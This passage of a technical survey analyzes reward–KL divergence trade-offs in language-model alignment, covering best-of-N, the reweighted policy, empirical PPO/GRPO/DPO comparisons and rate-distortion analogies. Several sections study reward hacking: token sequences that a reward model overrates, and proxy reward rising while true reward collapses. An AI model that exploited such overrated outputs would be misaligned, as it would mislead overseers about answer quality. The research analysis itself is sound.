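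The reweighted policy reaches the ceiling when rewards are exactly normal. For other rewards, using the measured standard deviation as σ is a mistake because it can make the ceiling too low. In the three-level example, the standard deviation of 0.67 would give a ceiling of 0.35 at 0.137 nats, but the reweighted policy gains 0.375 there. The rare good answers make the upper tail longer than that of a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. For any reward between 0 and 2, half the range is a valid σ, and σ = 1 raises the ceiling in the example to 0.52.

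### How far best-of-N moves from the reference

Best-of-N involves no training. The developer samples N answers from the reference, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. The resulting policy has a KL divergence from the reference of at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 100 this is 4.605 − 0.990, or 3.615 nats. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 adds only about 2.3 nats but takes ten times as much computation.

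The formula comes from replacing each answer with its rank u, the fraction of the reference's answers that score lower. If no two answers tie, a single sample is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, and the rank of the best of N samples has density N u^(N−1). The log of the ratio of these two densities is ln N + (N − 1) ln u. For the best of N samples, ln u averages −1/N, so the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. Several earlier papers treated this formula as exact. Mroueh proves that it is an upper limit under fairly mild conditions, and exact when the reward varies continuously and no two answers share a score.

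Ties can make the actual divergence much smaller than the formula's value. In the running example, a developer who samples 32 answers and selects one with a perfect grader gets a right answer with probability 0.806. The formula gives 2.50 nats, but the actual divergence is 1.93 nats because most samples tie at a reward of zero. Best-of-N is on the frontier here because it scales up the probabilities of all right answers by one factor and scales down those of all wrong answers by another.

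When rewards have more than two levels, best-of-n falls slightly short of the optimal trade-off. In the three-level example, best-of-2 reaches an average reward of 0.830 at a KL divergence of 0.121 nats, where the highest achievable average is 0.851. For normally distributed rewards, best-of-100 raises the average by 2.51σ at 3.615 nats, where the largest possible gain is 2.69σ.

Yang and colleagues explain why the shortfall is small, assuming that the model chooses each token independently and that the reward adds up over tokens. Best-of-N with N = e^K and the reweighted policy with budget K then earn nearly the same reward per token when answers are long. The two methods can also be close for short answers. In an example with three possible tokens, ten-token answers and a budget of 0.11 nats per token, N is about 3, and the average mix of tokens from best-of-3 is almost the same as the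 optimal one. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the comparison to models that, like real language models, choose each token based on the earlier ones.

Best-of-N also satisfies a max-divergence limit, while the reweighted policy with the same KL divergence may not. An output can appear only if it is among the N samples, so it is at most N times as likely as under the reference. Suppose the reward model wrongly ranks the running example's one-in-a-million harmful output above everything else. Best-of-100 then produces it at most one time in 10,000, whereas a KL limit of 3.615 nats alone would allow it up to 31% of the time.

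### Estimating the exact limit before training

The square-root law is only a ceiling, and σ is hard to know. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, give the gain of the reweighted policy exactly:

gain = λ [KL(π_λ‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π_λ)].

The sum in brackets, the KL divergence in both directions added together, is called the Jeffreys divergence. The proof starts from the definition of π_λ, which implies that the reward of any answer equals λ ln(π_λ/ρ) + λ ln Z. Averaging this reward over the reweighted policy's answers gives λ KL(π_λ‖ρ) + λ ln Z, and averaging it over the reference's answers gives −λ KL(ρ‖π_λ) + λ ln Z. The gain is the first average minus the second.

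In the three-level example the two divergences are 0.137 and 0.123 nats. Their sum times 1.44 is 0.375, as before.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues present the identity as an improvement on the square-root law, and its only assumption about tails is that Z is finite. But besides K, it requires knowing λ and the second divergence, which both depend on the details of the rewards. For normal rewards, the two divergences are equal and the identity reduces to σ√(2K).

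The more useful result is a second form of the same gain, which involves only the reference:

gain = covariance, over the reference's answers, of r and exp(r/λ)/Z.

A developer can estimate this frontier without training anything. They sample n answers to a prompt from the reference, score each answer's reward r, and weight it in proportion to exp(r/λ). The estimated gain is the weighted average reward minus the plain average. The estimated KL divergence is the weighted average reward divided by λ, minus ln Z. Repeating the calculation on the same samples for many values of λ traces the frontier. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and in their tests about a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough.

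Small values of λ need more samples, because a few high-scoring answers then carry nearly all the weight. However small λ is, the estimated divergence cannot exceed ln n, because the most extreme policy that n samples can represent always picks the same one. The estimated frontier therefore ends at 6.9 nats with 1,000 samples and at 9.2 nats with 10,000. Near that end, the estimated frontier is likely to be too low, because it cannot include answers better than the best one sampled.

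This matters most for a weak safe reference. If the reference solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a set of 10,000 samples will contain no solution about nine times out of ten. When that happens, the estimated gain is zero at every budget, although a budget of 8.7 nats would allow a success rate of 0.80. The estimator works well when the reference already gives good answers occasionally, which is more typical of a capable base model.

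### How close existing methods come

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared four methods with the estimated limit on two tasks. For safety, they used BeaverTails, a set of prompts written to elicit harmful answers, with Zephyr-7B as the base model and a reward model they trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. For summarization, they used the much smaller Pythia-1B and TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with human judgments of summaries. They estimated each frontier from 10,000 samples per prompt, with λ between 0.01 and 10.

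The four methods were best-of-N (with N from 1 to 10,000), PPO, GRPO and DPO. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that sample answers during training and reinforce those with high rewards. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. Because these three training methods are sensitive to their settings, the researchers tried 13 to 18 configurations of each on each task. The table lists each method's largest gain in average reward within the range of the estimated frontier, which was 9.14 nats for BeaverTails and 7.96 for TL;DR.

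| Method | BeaverTails gain | Share of limit | TL;DR gain | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

At every divergence, best-of-N stayed close to the limit, while the three training methods were well below it. The PPO figure for TL;DR comes from a noisy run. The researchers excluded that run and the second-best run from their main comparison, and the best remaining run gained 0.187.

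The agreement between best-of-N and the estimated limit is less informative at the largest divergences. The BeaverTails frontier ends at 9.14 nats, just under the maximum of 9.21 that 10,000 samples can represent. At that point, both the estimated limit and best-of-10,000 amount to the best answer in a pool of about 10,000, so they would agree even if the true frontier were higher. The estimate is much more reliable at moderate divergences, because the curves from 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly overlap there.

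The training methods fall too far short of the estimated limit for sampling error to explain the gap, and if the estimate is too low, the true gap is even larger. Repeating the GRPO and PPO runs with five random seeds gave similar results. It is less clear which of the two is better, because GRPO had the higher peak on both tasks, but PPO did better in the seed comparison, which measured the area under the whole curve.

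Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found the same pattern earlier in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where reinforcement learning gained less reward per nat of divergence than best-of-N. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that the training methods get too few samples per prompt, or that the rewards are badly calibrated across prompts, but they did not test either explanation. The comparison also puts training at somewhat of a disadvantage, because a trained model has to store its improvements for all prompts in one set of weights, whereas best-of-N searches afresh for each prompt. To approach the limit at high divergence, best-of-N had to generate and score nearly 10,000 answers for every answer it returned.

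With one λ for all prompts, these frontiers give the best average reward for a given average divergence, and the optimal policy diverges most on prompts where the rewards vary most. If a safety budget instead limits divergence on each prompt separately, each prompt needs its own λ, and the frontier is lower or at best equal. The rewards here measure safety or summary quality, and KL divergence is only a proxy for the general capability that the base model might lose. The gap between trained models and the frontier still matters for that loss, because a method that uses more divergence than necessary may add to the measured alignment tax.

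### When extreme rewards are too common

The reweighted policy exists only if Z is finite. If the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a high score t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, Z is infinite for every λ. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that there is no frontier in this case, because for any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget exceeds the target.

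Such a policy occasionally gives answers with extreme scores. Suppose the chance that a reference answer scores above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that raises this to once in a hundred increases the average score by at least about 10 points, with a divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference. A policy that instead scores above a million once in 100,000 answers gains at least about 10 points with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With normally distributed rewards, the same gain requires more divergence as the threshold rises, because the reference's chance of passing the threshold falls much faster.

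This is dangerous if the extreme scores are errors. Kwa and colleagues write the measured reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, some policies have a very high measured reward and a very small KL divergence, yet are no more useful than the reference. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, optimizing the measured reward also raises true utility, without limit if utility has no upper limit.

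A reward model that reads texts of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, so it has a highest score and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. Very high scores could still occur often enough to act like a heavy tail in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested for this by scoring 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger of the two. The scores looked roughly normal in two of the three tests, but the result for random text scored by the larger model was ambiguous.

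They also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would mean diverging from Llama by 13.35 nats, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

A later attack did find such sequences. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a small model to produce tokens, often nonsense, that a strong reward model scores highly. Under a KL penalty, the score from that reward model kept rising, while the score from a second reward model, which judged the decoded text, rose and then fell.

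To fix this, they penalize Rényi divergence of an order above 1, which gives large probability ratios more weight than KL divergence does. They prove that limiting this divergence keeps the gain finite even when the tail falls only as exp(−t^θ) with θ below 1. With a penalty of order 2 or 4, the second score levelled off instead of falling.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which they raised a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but stretches the extremes. With a KL penalty, answer quality as scored by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it mostly rose and levelled off. Part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty. They used the same coefficient throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never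 smaller than the KL divergence, so the higher orders also restrained the model more.

The stretching would not have changed which output best-of-N selects, because best-of-N uses only the outputs' ranking. Zhang and colleagues show that its reward under heavy tails stays finite and grows with a power of ln N.

### When the reward is only a proxy

The true reward can fall while the measured reward rises, even without heavy tails. A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and the best policy for the proxy gives extra probability to answers that the proxy scores too highly.

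The three-level example can be changed so that one answer in every hundred is useless but the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 6. The reference then gives 59% ordinary useless answers, 30% passable, 10% good and 1% overrated. Every row of the next table has the highest proxy score possible at its divergence from the reference.

| KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
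|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.34 | 1.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.83 | 2.35 | 0.63 |
| 3.00 | 4.80 | 0.28 |
| 4.61 | 6.00 | 0.00 |

Along the proxy's frontier, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward peaks at about a third of a nat and ends below where it started. The true reward's own frontier is much higher. Giving only good answers requires 2.30 nats and gives a true reward of 2.00.

The reweighted policy is optimal for the proxy, but here a quantilizer earns more true reward at the same KL divergence. The quantilizer samples from the best tenth of the answers, as ranked by the proxy, and picks the overrated answer 10% of the time and good answers the other 90%. At a divergence of 2.2 nats, its true reward is 1.80, against 0.42 for the reweighted policy, although its proxy reward is lower, at 2.4 against 4.0. Best-of-10 also does well, with a true reward of 1.49, but best-of-1,000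 would almost always return the overrated answer.

The example favors methods that cap probability ratios because its single error is rare and large. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between proxy and true reward for best-of-N and reinforcement learning. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxies to imitate it. As the KL divergence grew, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty increased the proxy reward at a given divergence but made no measurable difference to the gold reward.

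Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward was close to d(A − B ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and A and B depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. On this curve, the gain falls back to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

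Kwa and colleagues find these results puzzling because there should be no decline if reward errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. They think the likely explanation is that the errors are not independent. Suppose the proxy is accurate about very good and very bad answers but erratic about mediocre ones. Selecting for high proxy scores then favors mediocre answers whose errors happen to be large and positive. This can happen even if the proxy is right on average at every level of quality.

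The formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows how the loss depends on λ. An answer that the proxy overrates by some amount e gets an extra weight of exp(e/λ), so halving λ squares that factor. The covariance form also allows one reward for training and another for evaluation. A developer with trusted scores for a sample of the base model's answers can therefore predict, before training, where the true reward will start to fall. (The printed definition of this estimator swaps the two rewards, but the proof has them in the right order.)

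Averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent and cancel out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share. The usual training data can produce such errors, because people compare answers only in pairs. If annotators compare refusals only with other refusals, and helpful answers only with other helpful answers, adding a constant to the score of every refusal changes none of the comparisons. The reward model can then fit the data perfectly and still be badly wrong about whether to refuse.

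No algorithm removes the problem entirely. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) considers a reward model that gives the same top score to a group of answers. An alignment method then has no information for choosing among them, and the answers it chooses least often may be the ones with high true reward. This worst case is built to defeat the method, but it shows that a good outcome is not guaranteed even when the reward model is accurate on average.

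The divergence budget K is therefore useful even to a developer who cares only about reward, and its best size depends on how good the proxy is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyzes statistically how K should depend on the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model.

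## When is this trade-off a rate-distortion function?

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory describes a similar trade-off in data compression, between how much a description reveals about the original and how many errors remain in the copy. The theory has no reference model, but papers on alignment borrow from it. In the running example, the rate-distortion calculation and the calculation with a reference model both give 1.91 nats. Whether they agree in other cases depends on what information the reference model has and how it distributes probability over its outputs.

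### Shannon's problem

A sender observes something random, such as an image, and sends a description from which a receiver makes a copy. The rate is the average length of the description. The distortion is the average error of the copy, by whatever measure of error the designer chooses. For a long series of independent items, the lowest possible rate per item is the rate-distortion function,

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), subject to average distortion ≤ D,

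where X is the original, X̂ is the copy and I is the mutual information between them. The minimum runs over every way of making the copy depend, possibly at random, on the original. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, note that R never rises as D grows and that it is convex, so each further reduction in error costs at least as much as the one before. Exact formulas exist for only a few kinds of source.

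For example, a fair coin has the rate-distortion function ln 2 − H(D), where H(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. A perfect record of the tosses takes 0.69 nats per toss, but half of that is enough if 11% of the entries may be wrong.

For 20 equally likely answers, with D as the fraction of wrong outputs, the function is

R(D) = ln 20 − H(D) − D ln 19.

The first term is the uncertainty about the right answer before anyone sees the output. The other two terms bound the uncertainty that remains afterward. Not knowing whether the output is wrong contributes at most H(D) nats, and not knowing which of the other 19 candidates is right when it is wrong contributes at most D ln 19 nats. Both contributions reach their maximum when the errors are spread evenly over the wrong candidates. At 20% error, the formula gives 3.00 − 0.50 − 0.59, or 1.91 nats.

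### From divergence to mutual information

To apply this to a language model, replace the original with the prompt and the copy with the answer. Distortion becomes lost utility. Let p(x) be the frequency of prompt x, π(y|x) the deployed model, and ρ(y) a reference that ignores the prompt. The deployed model's average output, m(y), is its mix of answers over all prompts:

m(y) = Σ p(x) π(y|x).

For any prompt and answer,

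ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y)] = ln [π(y|x) / m(y)] + ln [m(y) / ρ(y)].

Now average each term over the prompts and the deployed model's answers. The left-hand side becomes the average KL divergence from the reference. The first term on the right becomes the mutual information between prompt and answer, by definition. The last term depends only on the answer, so it becomes the KL divergence of the average output from the reference:

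average KL(π‖ρ) = I(X; Y) + KL(m‖ρ).

The last term is never negative, so a model whose average divergence from ρ is at most K nats has a mutual information of at most K nats. Its error therefore cannot be lower than the rate-distortion function permits at a rate of K. This bound holds for every reference that ignores the prompt, but a model can reach it only if the reference equals the average output of a policy that is optimal for Shannon's problem.

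### Bounded rationality

This connection comes from research on bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers with limited resources. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) proposed that such a decision-maker trades off the utility of an action against the resources needed to find it, which they quantified using thermodynamics. They developed the idea in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012). The decision-maker starts with a default behavior, or prior, and uses resources in proportion to the KL divergence between that prior and its final behavior. The best policy is the reweighted reference from the reward–KL frontier, with the prior as the reference.

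In *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, Gottwald and Braun (2018) describe an agent that maximizes expected utility while keeping its average KL divergence from a fixed prior below a limit. This is the capability-cost problem with an average budget, except that they interpret the limit as scarce computation rather than a developer's caution.

Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, linked this trade-off to rate-distortion theory by asking which prior is best on average over many situations. In the identity above, the prior affects only the last term, which is zero when the prior equals the average output. That prior is therefore best, and the remaining penalty is the mutual information.

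One of their examples has two equally common tasks and four possible actions. Each task has a specialist action, worth 1 in that task and nothing in the other. A compromise action is worth 0.7 in both tasks, and the fourth action is worth nothing in either. With no information about the task, the best policy is to take the compromise action every time. With ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information, the decision-maker can always choose the right specialist action. The table applies the identity to three fixed references.

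| Fixed reference | Utility at zero budget | Budget needed for a utility of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the compromise | 0.700 | No finite budget |
| The two specialist actions, half each | 0.500 | 0.69 nats |
| All four actions equally | 0.425 | 1.39 nats |
| Rate-distortion limit | 0.700 | 0.69 nats |

No reference, including these, can reach the limit at both low and high budgets, because the best average output shifts from the compromise to the specialist actions as the budget grows. The uniform reference needs twice as many nats as necessary for a utility of 1, because half of them move probability away from the compromise and the worthless action, neither of which is the best choice in either task.

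*Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks* (Leibfried and Braun, 2016) describes the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard way to compute the rate-distortion limit. The algorithm starts with any reference that gives every answer some probability and finds the best policy for that reference. It then replaces the reference with the policy's average output distribution and repeats both steps until neither the policy nor the reference changes.

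A developer who relies on a safe reference cannot take the second step, replacing the reference, because they trust that particular model. Each replacement would move the reference towards the answers with the highest utility. If the utility measure overrated a harmful answer, the algorithm would make that answer common in the reference, and the divergence would no longer penalize it. Rate-distortion theory therefore gives a lower limit on the budget, but using its algorithm to reach that limit would give up the safety guarantee.

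### When the reference reads the prompt

The identity so far applies only to references that ignore the prompt, and language models use the prompt. If a reference already answers every question correctly, the deployed model can copy it at zero divergence, even though the mutual information between prompt and answer is high. That mutual information is therefore no longer a lower bound on the divergence budget.

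A version of the identity still holds. Sort the prompts into groups so that the reference gives the same distribution of answers to every prompt in a group, and let T be the group. Within a group, the reference ignores the remaining differences between prompts, so the earlier proof applies. Averaging over groups gives

average KL = I(X; Y | T) + average KL(m_T‖ρ_T),

where m_T and ρ_T are the average output and the reference's output for group T. The first term on the right is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the answer reveals about the prompt to someone who already knows the group.

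The deployed model therefore uses its budget to make distinctions that the reference does not already make. If the reference answers in the right language, on the right topic and in the right format, the deployed model can do the same without using any of it. In the running example, a group consists of questions with the same 20 candidates, to which the reference assigns equal probability. The prompt may well determine which candidate is right, but the reference cannot identify it.

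Suppose questions come from 1,000 equally common topics, each with its own 20 candidate answers. If the reference ignores the prompt, it guesses among all 20,000 answers, and raising its success rate to 0.80 takes 7.42 nats. Reaching the same success rate takes only 1.91 nats if the reference uses the prompt to identify the topic, because it then guesses among 20 answers.

*Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar et al., 2019) uses the same effect to speed up learning. In one type of task, a simulated body has to walk to a goal, and the agent is penalized for its KL divergence from a default policy that receives information about the body but not about the goal. The penalty is then an upper bound on the information about the goal that the agent uses, given what the default policy sees. Ordinary walking adds little to the penalty, which comes mainly from adapting the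 walk to the goal. The agents learned significantly faster on a range of tasks. Unlike a safe reference, the default policy learns alongside the agent and imitates its average behavior, which keeps the other term of the identity small.

Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, apply rate-distortion theory to language model alignment. They optimize a prior over answers that does not depend on the prompt, which yields a penalty on mutual information and makes the problem equivalent to rate-distortion. They then recover DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by setting the prior equal to DPO's reference model. The equivalence does not hold for DPO, however, because its reference model depends on the prompt. DPO's penalty is a KL divergence from that fixed model, and it can be smaller than the mutual information between prompt and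 answer.

Conditioning on groups is also of limited practical use, because a real language model rarely gives exactly the same distribution to two different prompts. Each group may therefore contain a single prompt, in which case the conditional mutual information is zero and the identity only equates the average KL divergence with itself. A developer could merge prompts on which the reference behaves almost identically, but would then have to account for the remaining differences. The ceiling from the binary KL divergence is usually more useful for real models because it depends only on the reference's success rate.

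### Why both calculations give 1.91 nats

The binary KL divergence measures how far a success rate of 0.80 is from the reference's 0.05. The rate-distortion function measures how much an output that is right 80% of the time reveals about the right answer. When the reference success rate is 1/20, the binary KL divergence equals the rate-distortion function, ln 20 − H(D) − D ln 19, at every error rate D, not just at 20%.

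The agreement depends on symmetry. Each candidate is equally likely to be right, so the best average output is uniform at every budget. The reference happens to be uniform too, so the last term of the identity is zero.

Now suppose the reference always gives half its probability to the same candidate and spreads the rest evenly over the other 19. Its average success rate is still 0.05, because each candidate is right equally often, and the rate-distortion function is still 1.91 nats at 20% error. But the smallest average KL divergence for a success rate of 0.80 rises to 2.28 nats, because the deployed model has to correct the reference's bias as well as find the right answer. The binary calculation applied to the average success rate gives 1.91 nats, which is a valid lower limit but is not attainable here.

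A better-informed reference reduces the budget needed. If the reference can rule out ten wrong candidates on each question and guesses among the remaining ten, reaching an accuracy of 0.80 takes only 1.36 nats. The answer must still carry 1.91 nats of information about which of the 20 candidates is right, but the reference supplies 0.54 of them. A developer who treated the rate-distortion function for all 20 candidates as a lower limit on the budget would therefore overestimate how much capability is lost by staying close to the reference.

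The trade-off also differs from the rate-distortion function when some answers are right more often than others. For example, if the right answer to 90% of a set of yes–no questions is "no", a system with no information about the individual question does best by always saying "no", which gives 10% error. A reference that imitates the frequencies of right answers says "yes" at random 10% of the time, which gives 18% error. The reference would have to stop imitating those frequencies to reach the rate-distortion limit at zero budget.

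### When the output must look like the original

The same conflict between low error and realistic frequencies arises in image compression. A compressed file is usually consistent with many possible originals. The copy with the smallest expected squared error is their average, which tends to look blurry and unlike a real image. Blau and Michaeli therefore add a second constraint to Shannon's problem. The distribution of copies must lie within a distance P of the distribution of originals:

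R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂), subject to average distortion ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P.

This is the rate-distortion-perception function. "Perception" refers to whether the copies look real, regardless of how closely they resemble their originals. A stricter realism requirement provably never lowers the rate needed for a given distortion. The function has an exact solution for the yes–no questions. At zero rate, requiring yes and no to appear as often in the outputs as in the right answers raises the error from 10% to 18%.

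When distortion is measured by squared error, perfect realism requires at most twice the expected error of the best copy. The best copy is the average of all originals consistent with the file, and its expected squared error is D*. The receiver can instead pick one of those originals at random, in proportion to its probability given the file. Copies chosen this way have exactly the same distribution as the originals. The true original and the random choice are independent given the file, and each has an expected squared distance of D* from the average, so the expected squared distance between them is 2D*.

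Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the whole curve. They consider a receiver who has some fixed measurement of the original, such as a noisy or low-resolution image, and measure realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Let P* be the distance between the distribution of best copies and that of originals. The lowest possible squared error at a permitted distance P is then

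D(P) = D* + (P* − P)², for P up to P*,

and D* for any larger P. The formula holds for every distribution with a finite variance. At P = 0 the error is D* + P*². Moving each best copy to its own original is one way to turn one distribution into the other, and its mean squared distance is D*. So P*² is at most D*, which again gives the limit of 2D*.

In a Gaussian example, the original is a number with variance 1, and the measurement adds independent noise, also with variance 1. The best estimate is half the measurement, which has a squared error of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. For centered Gaussians on a line, the distance P* is the difference between their standard deviations, here 1 − 0.707, or 0.293. Matching the original's distribution exactly therefore gives an error of 0.5 + 0.293², or 0.586. The receiver achieves this by dividing the measurement by √2 instead of 2, which restores the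 full variance. The error rises by 17%, compared with 100% for picking a consistent original at random. Allowing half the distance, 0.146, adds a quarter as much error, for a total of 0.521.

In this Gaussian case, the exact match multiplies the error by 2/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the original and the measurement. The factor is close to 1 for a good measurement and close to 2 for a nearly useless one.

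Freirich and colleagues also show that weighted averages of the lowest-error copy and the best exactly matching copy reach every point in between. They tested this on images by averaging the outputs of EDSR, a network with low error, and ESRGAN, a network trained for realism. The averages came closer to the estimated limit than the existing methods in the comparison.

Requiring the output distribution to match the source distribution exactly increases error more in compression at a fixed bit rate. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *On Perceptual Lossy Compression*, prove that this requirement doubles the lowest achievable squared error. The doubling is exact when the sender and receiver share no source of random numbers, the case that Salehkalaibar, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyze in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff Based on the Conditional-Distribution Perception Measure*. The receiver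 then has to generate the missing detail from its own random numbers, which are unrelated to the original.

### Matching on average or prompt by prompt

A safety constraint with zero tolerance reduces capability by far more than a factor of two because it applies to each prompt separately. The deployed model then has to copy the reference, which lowers success from 0.80 to 0.05 in the running example.

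A constraint on the averaged distribution would not lower the capable model's success rate there. The model is right 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, and each of the 20 candidates is the right answer equally often. Averaged over questions, its outputs are therefore uniform over the candidates, exactly like the reference's, so it satisfies the constraint even with zero tolerance.

The averaged constraint is also a weak safeguard, because a model could give the harmful output every time on one prompt in a million and never on the others without changing that output's overall frequency.

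However, conditioning on the input does not always carry a large penalty. Salehkalaibar and colleagues require the distribution of copies to match that of the originals separately for each compressed file. For squared error, they find that an exact match for each file carries no larger penalty than an exact match on average. Their target, the distribution of originals given the file, reflects all the information the file contains about the original, whereas in the safety problem a weak reference's output reflects only what the reference can infer from the prompt.

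In the running example, suppose that, given the evidence, one candidate has probability 0.80 and the others share the rest equally. Always choosing the likeliest candidate succeeds 80% of the time. Sampling from this distribution succeeds about 64% of the time, while sampling from the safe reference succeeds 5% of the time. Staying close to a distribution on every prompt sacrifices little accuracy when that distribution already contains the answer, which is one reason a model can stay near a capable base model without losing much capability.

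### Which results apply to safety constraints

The inequality between divergence and mutual information is also a theorem for safety constraints, provided that the information is conditional on what the reference already uses. It holds for any training method. It also holds for budgets that apply to each prompt separately, since a limit on every prompt is also a limit on the average, and for max-divergence budgets, since the KL divergence never exceeds the max-divergence. The bound can be loose in those two cases. For example, reaching 0.80 in the running example takes 2.77 nats of max-divergence, while the rate-distortion bound is only 1.91 nats.

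The inequality concerns capability and does not protect against harm. A model that gave the harmful output to every prompt would have zero mutual information between prompt and answer, because its answer would never change. All of its divergence, 13.8 nats, would come from the other term, the distance between its average output and the reference. Rate-distortion theory removes that term by choosing the best reference, which also removes the part of the budget that would have ruled out such a model.

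The choice of KL divergence is an assumption in both fields. In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, Gottwald and Braun (2019) assume that a decision-maker uses resources to narrow down its options, and show that many different cost functions fit this description. KL divergence stands out because its values add up exactly when a decision is split into stages, such as choosing a category and then an item within it. The same property lets developers add up divergences over tokens, but it does not show that a nat of divergence represents a fixed amount of danger.

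The factor-of-two limit applies to safety only by analogy. Its proof requires squared error, a target distribution that matches the real originals, and a constraint on averages or on a well-informed target. A developer who keeps a model close to a weak reference on every prompt meets neither of the last two conditions, and squared error seldom measures the quality of a text answer.

Some papers prove limits on alignment that resemble these but concern a different channel. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, studies how much human feedback can reveal about what people want. If there are M equally likely targets and the feedback carries at most C nats about them, a learner that has to identify the target fails with probability at least

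1 − (C + ln 2) / ln M.

With 20 targets and 1 nat, the simpler formula gives a failure rate of at least 0.435, close to the exact rate-distortion limit of 0.444. The 0.444 limit also applies to a model within 1 nat of the uniform reference in the running example. But the nat in Cao's bound measures information the learner receives from people, while the nat in a divergence budget measures how far two models' outputs may differ. Better feedback would lower Cao's limit without changing the limit from the divergence budget.

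*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) distinguishes a shortage of information from a restriction on outputs. The paper illustrates the shortage with a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. Different severities within one step of the scale produce the same report, so even a perfect model cannot tell them apart.

To illustrate the restriction, they describe a system that must keep its stated probability that a patient needs urgent care below a cap. If the true probability is 0.9 and the cap is 0.6, the system's answer is 0.23 nats from the ideal one, however accurately it assesses the case. This second limit is closer to a safety constraint, and its proof doesn't use rate-distortion theory. A richer prompt, such as one with images, could reduce the first loss but not the second.

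*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) goes further in treating alignment as communication. It models an AI system and a person as each able to distinguish a limited number of situations, and proves that the information needed to align them is at least the logarithm of the ratio of those two numbers. If the system can distinguish 16 situations and the person 4, the minimum is ln(16/4), or 1.39 nats. The paper presents its bounds as predictions of how the required information scales, and does not calculate it for any real language model and user. That would require estimating how many situations each can distinguish, which the paper calls the key open problem.

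## What do privacy–utility frontiers add?

Rate-distortion theory treats every nat of information in an answer the same. A developer concerned with safety wants to share some information with the user and withhold other information, as does anyone who publishes sensitive data. For example, a hospital might want to release patient records for research without revealing who has cancer. Deleting the diagnosis from each record is not enough, because age, weight and medication can reveal it.

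The privacy–utility frontier is the highest utility achievable at each permitted level of leakage of sensitive information. Information-theoretic privacy measures leakage by how much the output reveals about a chosen secret. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one person's record can affect the output.

### Releasing useful data while hiding a secret

Let X be the useful data, S the secret, and U whatever the publisher releases. Sankar, Rajagopalan and Poor (2011), in *Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in Databases*, treat a large database as many independent rows drawn from a known distribution. They measure utility by the average distortion between the public columns and their released versions, and privacy by equivocation, H(S|U), the uncertainty about the private columns that remains after someone sees the release. Since H(S|U) = H(S) − I(S;U), high equivocation means the release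 and the secret share little mutual information.

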